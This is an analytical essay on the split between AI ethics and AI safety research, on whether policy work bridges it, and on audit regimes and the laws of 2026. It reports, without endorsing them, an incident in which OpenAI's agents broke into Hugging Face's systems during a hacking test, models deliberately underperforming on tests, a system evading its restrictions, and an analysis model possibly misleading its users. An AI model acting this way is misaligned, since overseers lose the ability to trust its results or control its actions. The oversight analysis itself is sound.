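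The readers then went back to the papers where they and the model differed, read its written rationale, and changed their mark if it convinced them. After this step kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and the rarer modes held 163 papers. The higher kappas are weak evidence that an independent reader would agree with the model, because these readers had seen its arguments first. Agreement was weaker on integration, the only mark that separates bridging from confrontation, so the split of 59 to 32 between them is less certain than it looks.

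The disengagement figure is more reliable because the group is so large. But if the model had mislabeled even 1% of the papers in it, another 34 would belong in the rarer modes, which is more than the total number of confrontational papers.

### Where the crossing happens

The two camps engage with each other mostly on values and governance, and hardly at all on engineering. About 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning and whose values a system should follow, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones. None of the 59 bridging papers works on making models robust against attack or unusual input, while a fifth of the disengaged papers do. On this evidence, policy should be among the easier areas for the camps to engage with each other, since it is mostly about values and governance.

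Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had another model group the risks and remedies in the 163 papers into fifteen themes. One theme, which includes auditing and incident reporting, is that public oversight of AI needs knowledge and enforceable authority. It appears in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the two camps, but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers that do and 7 of the 26 confrontational ethics papers. One of the safety papers recommends audit reporting standards "independent of the firms being audited", which many ethics researchers would support.

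When ethics authors write about both oversight and safety research, they more often argue against the safety camp than build something with it. The ethics camp has also produced a large literature on auditing for bias and on documenting data and models, but most of those papers never discuss AI safety, so they count as disengaged. The comparison rests on so few papers that one more bridging paper would have doubled the ethics share, and the two researchers did not check this round of coding against an independent reader's.

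There is also weak evidence that the two literatures are drawing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of ethics and safety papers year by year and found that the wording has become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers. They caution that the AI writing tools researchers now use may be making all scientific prose sound the same.

### The writing both studies leave out

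These counts include policy researchers mostly by accident. Roytburg and Miller excluded preprints, partly because they aren't peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting a paper twice.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified all the papers they collected from RAND, GovAI, AISI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as safety research. Their ethics papers all came from two conferences, FAccT and AIES, so a report from AI Now or the Ada Lovelace Institute could be included only if its authors also presented it at one of them. They also set aside the sociotechnical approach to safety that Lazar and Nelson had called for because they found its meaning too unclear, although they name it as a natural candidate for bridging the two fields.

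Think-tank reports, consultation responses and testimony are therefore largely missing. Any claim that policy work weakens the division is about the people who write these documents, and there are many of them. When the Australian government asked for comments on AI, think tanks, universities and other research institutions sent 66 responses, 14.8% of the total, according to *Lost in Translation* (2025).

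*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines a much larger collection from the United States. It covers the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments that companies, universities, charities and others sent to federal agencies on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups and government bodies cited more research and more law than other commenters, and businesses offered less evidence overall. The research cited was split almost evenly between peer-reviewed articles and preprints, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints.

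Tran and colleagues sorted commenters by type of organisation, so their categories do not show whether a charity worries about biased hiring software or engineered pandemics. They found that commenters of every type tended to cite themselves, and that a small cluster of organisations made more than half of all self-citations. An organisation that mostly cites its own reports could be as closed off as any academic camp, but a co-authorship network would not show this.

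Scoring policy texts on several aims would avoid forcing them into two camps. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) rate AI policy proposals separately on safety and security, civil and human rights, national security, competition, and industrial policy. A bill can score high on both safety and rights, which a single scale from ethics to safety cannot show. The ratings describe only the proposal, however, and its drafters may have wanted different things from the same clause.

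Overton, a database described in *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), tracks policy documents from over a thousand sources, including governments, think tanks and campaign groups, along with the research they cite. Its data could show whether think tanks that others place in opposite camps cite the same papers. Tran and colleagues describe a study of US congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the cited papers had citations from both the Democratic and the Republican side. If AI policy follows that pattern, a policy researcher's party may predict what they read better than their camp does.

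## The argument that policy work makes the division unimportant

Academic papers show few signs that the two camps are coming together, but most of what policy researchers write never becomes an academic paper. The erosion claim is that doing policy work weakens the distinction between the camps, because people who fear very different harms sometimes recommend the same measure. People who make the claim rarely spell out the steps, but it needs four premises:

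1. Policy work forces people to choose instruments, such as audits or reporting duties, instead of only ranking harms.
2. The same instruments serve the aims of both camps.
3. People who agree on an instrument start to work together.
4. People who work together come to care less about which camp they belong to.

If only the last premise is false, governments would still get measures that both camps support. The division would then matter less for the law, although researchers would still identify with one camp. The camps would fade only if all four premises are true.

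### The bridging papers

Much of the literature on reconciling the camps is written in terms of near-term and long-term concerns instead of ethics and safety. These pairs overlap but don't match exactly. Bristow and colleagues dislike "near-term" because discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" because failures to control AI may do serious damage within a decade.

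The idea that one policy can serve both sides is older than the public quarrel of 2023. Seth Baum, who works on global catastrophic risk, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody has to choose between short-term and long-term threats when some actions address both (Baum, 2016). He developed the argument in a journal paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018). There he described "presentists", who want attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to radically transformative AI. He argued that the two groups have nothing to debate when an activity helps with both kinds of AI, because "either position yields the same prescriptions".

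Baum's presentists are a wider group than the ethics camp, since they include engineers who build narrow systems and regard the social effects as somebody else's job. He therefore proposed a new division between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its own sake. This would put presentists and futurists who care about society on the same side, against the intellectualists.

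Baum expected policy to help in two ways. Lawyers and officials learn about the technology by working on rules for today's systems, and those rules create government jobs for AI experts, which will be useful if the technology becomes more dangerous. Some measures, such as setting up institutions to govern AI, may last through large changes in the technology. Baum thought it would often be useful to emphasise near-term issues, since officials care more about them, and he expected some of the people recruited this way to start caring about future generations too. He presents this as a gain for both sides, but an ethics researcher could reasonably see it as a plan to recruit people to the safety camp.

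In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a two-page comment, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the divide a mistake and argued that each side would benefit from reading the other's work. Today's research directions and policies could affect the long-term outcomes that one side worries about, so that side should care about them. People who work on immediate problems could use the long-term side's forecasts and contingency plans. This is a good case for exchanging ideas, but it doesn't show that the two sides would support the same laws.

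Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went further and replaced the single distinction with four. Researchers differ by degree in how advanced the AI systems they study are, how far ahead they look for effects, how certain those effects have to be, and how much priority they give to extreme ones. Someone who asks whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent is studying how current technology might affect the distant future, so neither "near-term" nor "long-term" describes the work. Prunkl and Whittlestone placed most of their own research in roughly this area, which they thought others had neglected.

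They also showed how the two-camp picture leads people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had used a survey of experts to argue that superhuman AI was not coming soon and so posed no existential threat. But Nick Bostrom, whose argument he was attacking, had not assumed it was. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger now.

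Prunkl and Whittlestone's four scales make the camps look less distinct, but the scales don't remove the dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the tension between working on extreme harms and on well-understood ones was perhaps a central cause of the divide. To address it, they proposed that researchers state their assumptions openly and try to understand other people's. Bristow and colleagues added more scales in 2024, including how much control individuals should have over AI and whether companies gain from talk of extinction. They also pointed out that political and demographic identities cut across both camps.

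### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas recommended that researchers set some of their disagreements aside, a method they took from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. This is nearly the opposite of the open discussion of assumptions that Prunkl and Whittlestone recommended.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how law can work in a society whose members disagree about basic values. His answer was the incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a result and a narrow reason for it but leave the deeper reasons open. One of his examples is a speed limit of 60 miles an hour. Two judges can agree that the limit makes sense and that a driver broke it, even if one thinks punishment should deter and the other thinks it should give offenders what they deserve. Sunstein (1995) adds in *Incompletely Theorized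 Agreements* that when people disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular.

Sunstein also described the reverse kind of agreement, in which people share a general principle but disagree about cases. Legislators who cannot settle on a standard may tell an agency that its rules must be "feasible" or "reasonable", leaving officials who took no part in the bargain to decide what the word means. The speed limit settles Jones's case, but an instruction to be reasonable only postpones the argument.

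Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy while Stix was coordinating the European Commission's expert group on AI. They recommended such agreements where a shared problem needs urgent action and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon. They suggested four areas: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting people's political independence from systems that shape what they see and think. On the last of these, one researcher may fear surveillance by companies and another may fear that one generation will use the technology to impose its values on all later ones, but both could support a rule that makes the operators of such systems accountable.

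Stix and Maas also thought that public quarrels do harm, because officials who watch experts fight may start treating them as rival interest groups. They cite the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s, who largely agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Nanotechnology researchers had a bitter public dispute in 2003, and Stix and Maas think they missed a chance to influence policy on their field. These are selected examples, and Stix and Maas draw modest conclusions from them. The missile scientists are also an imperfect model, because they agreed about the danger as well as the remedy.

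Incident reporting is not on Stix and Maas's list, but it illustrates the idea. Suppose a bill requires AI developers to tell a regulator about serious incidents. A researcher who studies discrimination may support it because a person wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm can rarely find out whether the same thing happened to thousands of others. A researcher who fears loss of control may support it because a small failure, such as a system getting around its restrictions during a test, could be a warning of a larger one. The legislature can pass the bill without deciding which reason is better.

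But somebody still has to define "serious". A definition that requires deaths or a large amount of damage would exclude most wrongful refusals, and one that requires someone to have already suffered harm would exclude the escape during a test. Until the term is defined, a reporting duty is like the instruction to be reasonable, because developers can't tell from the text whether they have broken it.

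### Objections and replies

The definition of an incident is a small example of a general objection to the premise that policy work forces people to choose instruments. Often they first have to choose only a name, and people who choose the same name may want different instruments. Two people may both recommend licences for AI developers, for example. One wants licences that are hard to get, because a regulator can supervise a handful of companies more easily than hundreds. The other fears the power of those few companies and wants licences that a small firm can afford. Their disagreement appears only when someone drafts the conditions.

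A defender of the erosion claim can reply that bills do get drafted, and that deadlines force people to settle details they could argue about for years in journals. They often do this by including what each side wants. For example, if 30 members of a 100-member legislature care most about discrimination and another 30 care most about catastrophe, neither group can pass a bill alone, but together they can pass one with a clause for each. Such trades are common in politics and can produce good law, but they only require each group to tolerate the other's clause. An agreement on a single clause that both groups want is better evidence for the erosion claim.

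One problem with the premise that the same instruments serve both camps is that vague agreements tend to break down when someone has to settle their scope or fund them. Baum suggested that policy phrased in general terms, such as an instruction to choose the AI design "more beneficial to society", could stay relevant as the technology changed. Almost everyone could agree to that instruction, but a regulator couldn't apply it without deciding whose benefit counts. Budgets make the question harder to avoid, since an agency with ten inspectors has to decide how many will examine hiring software and how many will test frontier models, even if the law that created it mentions both.

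Stix and Maas anticipated much of this. They warned that an agreement could prove brittle if AI changes quickly, because the parties never worked out its limits. They also thought that agreeing on a phrase like "responsible AI development" could be the worst outcome, since it would hide the disagreement and still produce no policy. They advised agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named tests. That is sensible advice, but more specific text is more likely to bring out the differences that the agreement was supposed to set aside.

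Bristow and colleagues offer a different reply: let institutions manage the conflict. A government can make separate departments responsible for different harms, so that nobody has to prove that one matters more. Officials still have to divide the budget, but they then do so openly. This arrangement may work well and still leave the two camps working separately, much like the compartmentalized coexistence that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe.

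Money also affects whether agreement leads to cooperation, because the side that pays for a joint project can usually decide its questions. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that works on accountability for automated systems, has argued that cooperation with longtermists fails for a related reason. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that work on present accountability and long-term safety research could inform each other in theory. In practice, they say, one way of thinking is "designed to override the other". Once the expected toll of extinction includes everyone who might live in future, no harm to people alive now can outweigh it. A partner who reasons like this will support a shared measure only until it conflicts with reducing the risk of extinction.

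Loi and colleagues add that funding is lopsided. They report that Coefficient Giving has put $336 million into safety research focused on alignment. A fellowship it funded placed an adviser with the US senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is evidence of access, but not of what the adviser recommended or whether the senator listened. Loi and colleagues give no total for the other side, where American foundations have pledged more than $336 million through Humanity AI alone. Pledges are hard to compare with past grants, and Bristow and colleagues note that some people in the safety camp dispute that there is an imbalance.

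A better reply than arguing about totals is that not everyone who worries about catastrophe does the calculation that Loi and colleagues describe. Prunkl and Whittlestone found substantial disagreement among such people about why the risks matter. AlgorithmWatch is also open to borrowing forecasting methods, provided that they don't distract from justice and autonomy. An outsider could check whether anyone meets that condition for cooperation. The objection would still apply to any project in which one side wrote the brief, chose the staff and funded the work.

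The premise that cooperation weakens identity is the hardest to defend, because people can work together for years without changing their identity. Parties in a coalition government share ministries and then campaign against each other at the next election. Sunstein's theory gives no reason to expect cooperation to weaken identity either. He thought that agreements on particulars let people show respect for one another because nobody has to attack anyone's deepest commitments. Stix and Maas did not want the communities to merge and thought that diversity is generally good for a field. The best account of how the camps could cooperate therefore also explains how they could remain separate.

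The most useful reply comes from Bristow and colleagues, who draw on research into political conflict that treats the sorting of opinions into two exclusive groups as a risk factor for destructive conflict. When someone publicly agrees with the other side or criticises their own, caricatures of the two sides become harder to believe, and others who privately thought the same may speak up. Policy work creates many occasions for this, since a researcher who testifies for a bill may find an old opponent testifying for it too. But the research is about conflict in general, and it doesn't establish that AI researchers behave the same way after a committee hearing. Bristow and colleagues also withheld some references and thanked none of their commenters by name because the topic was so sensitive. At least in 2024, they thought that being seen in this discussion could have bad consequences for the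 people involved.

A defender of the argument can also make a weaker claim, that people may keep identifying with a camp as long as their camp no longer predicts what they recommend. This claim is reasonable and probably more useful to a legislator, but it gives up the idea that the camps will dissolve.

### Evidence that would decide it

Each premise makes a claim about what people do, so records of policy work can count for or against it.

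| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work forces a choice of instruments | People from both camps propose actual wording, with definitions, thresholds and deadlines | They endorse a measure by name and leave its contents to others |
| The same instruments serve both camps | One clause, once in force, helps to expose both discrimination and catastrophic dangers | Each camp needs its own clause, or work on one harm takes staff from the other |
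| Agreement leads to working together | People with no earlier connection write drafts or testify together after backing the same measure | They send separate letters in support, or one side sets the terms of every joint project |
| Working together weakens camp identity | The same people later defend the other camp's concerns when they gain nothing by it | The old quarrel resumes when the bill passes or fails |

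Evidence about identity is the hardest to collect, because people choose their jobs. Those who go into policy may have cared less about the camps to begin with, so a survey that found policy researchers relaxed about the division would be weak evidence that the work had changed them. A fair test would follow the same people from before they joined a shared project until some time after it ended, and compare them with researchers who stayed out of policy, since both groups might be changing in the same way for another reason. One possible reason is a common opponent, as Baum proposed. If the two camps unite against people who want to develop AI with no restrictions, they may become friendlier even if they never agree on any policy text.

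Timing matters for cooperation too. Two people may write a joint submission because they already trusted each other, perhaps from graduate school or an earlier employer, in which case working on the same policy instrument did not cause their cooperation. Researchers who first meet in a consultation and go on to write together are much better evidence that shared policy work leads to cooperation, though such cases are probably rarer.

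A study that relied on what others wrote about a researcher could miss a change in how she sees herself, since they may still label her by an old grant or job. Interviews could reveal the change.

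## Auditing: one instrument, two kinds of harm

People in both camps want audits. The 2023 pause letter called for them, and by then researchers who study discrimination had spent years testing facial recognition and hiring software from the outside. Auditing is therefore a good test of the premise that the same instruments can serve both camps.

### How an audit works

An audit compares what a product or organisation does with what it is supposed to do. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) use roughly this definition in *Outsider Oversight* and point out that it is narrower than a general inquiry into a product's effects. The auditor needs an object to examine, which may be a single model, a product that uses the model, or a company's process for making safety decisions. The auditor also needs a standard, such as a law, a technical norm or the company's own published promises. Without one, an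 examiner may still find something alarming but has no agreed basis for saying that the company failed.

An auditor's access limits what they can find. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read the outputs, as any customer can. White-box access lets them inspect the model's internal workings, and grey-box access allows part of that. Access to documents and people also matters, including test logs, the minutes of the meeting that approved a release, and the staff who attended it. An auditor who only queries a chatbot may find that it refuses to help with a cyberattack, but won't learn whether the company uses a more capable version internally.

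Anyone who wants to rely on an audit also needs to know who chose and paid the auditor, what happens if the findings are bad, and how much of the report is public, since even a damning report may change very little if only the company's lawyers read it.

Companies carry out internal audits with their own staff. In a contracted audit, which auditors call second-party, a customer checks its supplier or hires someone to do so. For example, a city might have software tested for bias before buying it. In a third-party audit, an independent body carries out the audit, usually against an existing standard. Raji and colleagues give the example of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that Facebook hired in 2018 to assess how Facebook's entry into Myanmar had affected human rights.

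That example also shows how loose the term "third-party" is. Facebook engaged the organisation that was examining it, and some people would call this third-party while others would not. Raji and colleagues therefore also ask whether the examiner has a job or a contract with the target. Journalists and academics who test a product without permission have neither, though by convention their work doesn't count as an audit.

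### From accountability research to frontier AI

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a framework that companies could use to audit their own algorithms. Gebru and Mitchell were among the nine authors, who presented it at the conference now called FAccT.

Two years later Raji and three Stanford co-authors, two of them from the law school, described what internal audits miss. Internal auditors tend to check what regulators and customers care about. A company that sells policing software, for example, will listen to the police who use it, but residents of the neighbourhoods they patrol are not its customers. Companies can also suppress their own researchers' findings, and Raji and colleagues cite cases at Google and Facebook.

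Outsiders have sometimes found problems that official testers overlooked. The US standards agency NIST tested facial recognition regularly, but for years it did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began to do so only after Gender Shades, an outside audit from the Algorithmic Justice League, and found that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

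Raji and colleagues then compared audit systems in finance, health care, environmental protection and other fields. Nearly all had specific standards, and every one gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outside testers of AI products mostly lacked. They concluded that audits were unlikely to make anyone accountable without rules for auditors' access, independence and qualifications, and for what happens after an audit.

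Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi have taken up the same problems for large language models, proposing audits at three layers: the company's governance, the model, and each application that uses it. This division suits both camps, because an auditor would look for biased hiring decisions in the application layer and for help with building weapons in the model layer.

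Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Their paper appeared at the ethics conference FAccT, and its coauthors include David Krueger and Max Tegmark, who have both publicly argued for taking extreme risks from AI seriously. Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban outsiders who test AI systems uninvited but in good faith, because companies' terms of use can forbid tests that would expose flaws. The promise would protect someone testing whether a model produces racist outputs as much as someone testing whether it gives instructions for making a pathogen.

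The most detailed proposal so far comes from AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage now works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts with deep access to non-public information to verify what frontier developers claim about safety and security, and to check their practices against relevant standards. They describe four levels of assurance:

| Level | Time and access | What it can reveal | Rough cost |
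|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months; queries to one system, some internal documents | Glaring gaps, obvious dangerous abilities | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; partial access to internals, staff interviews | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years; full access | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; full access, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

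Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain. They recommend the lowest level for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced companies. They designed level 4 for purposes such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, but thought it was infeasible at the time of writing.

The paper has 48 authors, from GovAI, METR, Apollo Research, universities, an insurance company, a product-testing company and two think tanks that generally favour lighter regulation. All but Brundage are listed with the caveat that they may not endorse every claim. None lists an affiliation with AI Now, Data & Society, DAIR or the Ada Lovelace Institute. The authors differ more in profession and political outlook than in camp, although the paper does list earlier work on internal algorithmic auditing among its foundations.

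Its scope leans the same way. Auditors would look at misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The examples include clearly present harms, such as fraud, sexual images made without consent and leaks of users' data, but not discrimination.

The proposal has two other limits for people who study unequal treatment. It applies to companies that develop frontier models, so a firm that only builds a hiring product on another company's model falls outside it. Also, when Brundage and colleagues checked their categories against 300 recent AI incidents, they set aside those that had not done very significant harm, which would probably have excluded an unfair rejection of one job applicant. They do say that upstream audits need to be combined with checks on particular uses, and that a reader could accept their method but prefer a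 different scope.

### A hiring tool and a frontier developer

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias, and to publish a summary of the results. The main calculation is each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the tool passes 400 of the men and 280 of the women, the selection rates are 40% and 28%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40, or 0.70.

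Federal hiring guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, and this tool would have needed to pass 320 women to reach 0.80. The city's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer who publishes 0.70 has complied with the audit requirement, though a rejected applicant might use the figure in a discrimination claim.

The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool works. Software that chose applicants at random would be useless but would score about 1.0 for every large group. Raji and colleagues report that critics accused Twitter, Facebook and HireVue, which makes hiring software, of focusing on fairness in a way that drew attention away from harder questions, such as privacy and whether a product works.

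Suppose a frontier developer has published a safety framework in which it promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a stated limit until extra safeguards are working. An auditor picks the latest release, asks for the test records, and reruns a sample of the tests to see whether the results match. The auditor then checks that customers are using the version the company tested, reads the record of the release decision, and interviews the people who made it. If the model scored above the limit, the auditor also has to establish that the safeguards were working on the day of release.

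A frontier audit ends in a judgement, for instance that the company followed its release rule for this model with two exceptions. Nobody has measured any harm, because the harm the rule is meant to prevent has not happened. An auditor of a hiring tool can count thousands of past decisions, but a frontier auditor has to rely on tests that stand in for an attack. Brundage and colleagues warn that such tests can mislead if a company has tuned its model to them, or if the model deliberately underperforms.

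| Step | Hiring tool | Frontier developer | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the object | One tool | The company's safety practices | No |
| Choose the standard | A formula in the city's rules | The developer's own framework | No |
| Gather evidence | Records of who passed | Capability tests, documents, interviews | Only the habit of checking records |
| Confirm that the audited version is the one in use | Yes | Yes, though models change more often | Yes |
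| Keep the auditor independent | No stake in the tool or employer | No stake in the developer | Yes |
| State the result | A ratio for each group | A judgement and how confident the auditor is | No |
| Publish | A summary | A summary without confidential details | Yes |

The same rules for auditors' conduct work well for both kinds of audit, but the technical skills hardly transfer. A statistician can quickly check selection rates and impact ratios, and a biologist can test whether a model gives out dangerous information about pathogens, but neither may be able to do the other's job. A regulator could therefore write one code of conduct for both audits but would need to hire two kinds of specialists.

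### What the laws of 2026 require

Illinois was the first state to require an annual audit of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the audits begin on 1 January 2028. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models must publish a safety framework, and independent auditors must check whether they follow it. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general receive the full report, and the public gets a redacted summary. According to WTOP's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), New York's law requires only one audit, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to apply.

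TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected to the Illinois audits. Its representative told a committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, CBS News reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work. His reply addressed who could do the audits, but not the lack of standards. Raji and colleagues had similarly warned in 2022 that unclear standards could produce unfocused and expensive audits. TechNet's objection is reasonable even if the companies behind it would prefer no audits at all.

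Later amendments specified who may audit and what an audit must include. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors. AB 1405 creates a state register, and from 2029 only auditors on it may sell covered AI audits in California. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that could impair their objectivity. They must also wait 12 months before assigning anyone to audit work that person was responsible for at the company. SB 813 lets organisations apply for a higher, state-recognised status.

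Neither law requires developers to have an audit, though having one can reduce their legal liability. Nine days after signing, Newsom ordered officials to meet some of the deadlines about a year early and raised the possibility of placing state-recognised auditors inside frontier companies.

Of these laws, California's comes closest to giving both camps one instrument, because its definition of a covered audit includes any audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, whatever harm that law addresses. An auditor checking a frontier developer's safety framework would have to register. On a plain reading, so would one checking whether an employer obeys the state's new limits on using automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, defended it by appealing to both communities and critical infrastructure, and said that industry cannot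 "simply grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Brundage and colleagues also use the homework comparison.

Legislators still write separate audit requirements for each harm. Illinois's annual audit covers catastrophic risk, while New York City's covers discrimination in hiring. Another California law of September 2026, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to get independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. On the test set out earlier, this separation counts against the premise that one clause can serve both camps. It supports a weaker version, that both camps gain from the same rules on independence and registration. Researchers from both camps could work on those rules together without discussing which harm is worse.

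### Three outside investigators at OpenAI

Outsiders can also learn from access that a company grants voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI agreed to let in two people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group that has received money from Coefficient Giving. They worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

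METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigators' access in unusual detail. OpenAI provided about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. The investigators also questioned nine of the company's researchers. They saw far more than any customer could, but they could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They also could not search the company's systems themselves and had to rely on OpenAI to supply the data they requested.

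OpenAI's first selection contained about 285 records. After the investigators pointed out the gaps in their drafts, the company invited them back twice and supplied a much fuller set. OpenAI deserves credit for this, and METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, but the quality of the evidence depended on the company's willingness to respond.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the company's planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general account of the terms, and it limited direct quotation of the agents' reasoning to 30 passages. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from redactions it had marked,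 nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

Three people could not read records that often ran to millions of words, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR reported errors that it had caught late and said it could not rule out that the model had misled its users.

This was not an audit by Raji and colleagues' definition, because nobody compared OpenAI's conduct with a standard. No law required anyone to act on the findings. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a complete investigation would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would work, which could take weeks or months. American crash investigators can compel a company to hand over records, and those who examined Uber's fatal test drive learned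 how its managers behaved. METR could investigate only within the limits OpenAI set.

An ethics researcher investigating why a benefits system had refused thousands of claims would want the same kind of access, including the full logs, the chance to question the people who built it and the right to publish. Britain's AISI already tests some models before release under voluntary arrangements, but access this deep is rare, and so far developers have mostly granted it to groups that study misuse and loss of control.

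### Audit-washing, and who pays the auditor

Critics use the term audit-washing for the practice of citing an audit to make a company look more responsible than it is. Raji and colleagues describe the practice without using the term. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups and said it had used a test method devised by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Even if the accuracy claim was correct, it did not address critics' complaint that Clearview had collected people's faces without their consent or a legal right to them.

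A frontier developer can do something similar by writing itself an easy standard. If its framework promises only to "consider" the results of safety tests, an auditor will find that the developer complied. Brundage and colleagues note that companies' frameworks often set the level of unacceptable risk very high and describe their safeguards vaguely. An auditor may also examine only the best-behaved product and give readers the impression that the whole company is sound.

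The statutes provide part of the answer. The Illinois law lists subjects that every framework must address, including risk thresholds, incident response and protection of the model from theft, and it prohibits material misstatements about catastrophic risk or compliance. A developer can still set a weak threshold, but it has to publish it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to apply industry best practice alongside the company's own policies, and to state in every report what they left out and how confident they are. A reader who learns that a favourable audit lasted three weeks and only queried the model can then give it less weight.

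These remedies help only if auditors are willing to write unfavourable reports about the companies that usually pay them. Brundage and colleagues warn of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the firms they examine, and compare the danger with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. Under financial auditing rules, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees usually counts as a threat to its independence. To stay at 10%, a firm needs at least ten clients, and there may not be ten frontier developers willing to hire the same auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that AI might need a higher limit.

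Brundage and colleagues list other ways to fund audits, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and businesses that rely on audited models. They particularly like insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk. Insurance works best for harms that lead to claims. Someone rejected by a hiring tool may never find out why and so never sue, and a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. A regulator's fund would suit both camps better, although it would depend on politicians to keep it full. There is little evidence on how well any of these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend one.

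Changing who pays would not remove every pressure. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models for its analysis, and it depends on good relations with developers for future access. In a footnote, its investigators said they worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction choices, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal right of access would remove that worry, since a company could not respond to a harsh report by refusing future access.

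Illinois has made the audit compulsory but leaves developers to hire their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, so the legislature has time to reconsider.

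## Compute governance: one lever, several purposes

Compute governance covers rules on chips, data centres and computing time that governments use to see or influence who builds AI systems. Regulators can use it to find out which companies are training frontier models, which they need to know before anyone can audit those companies. Much of the literature comes from people who worry about catastrophic misuse, but people who study market power or the environment have their own reasons to care about chips.

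### Why chips are easier to govern than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for compute governance. Its 19 authors included five people at OpenAI, four at GovAI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the economist Diane Coyle. They compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and concluded that compute is the easiest to govern.

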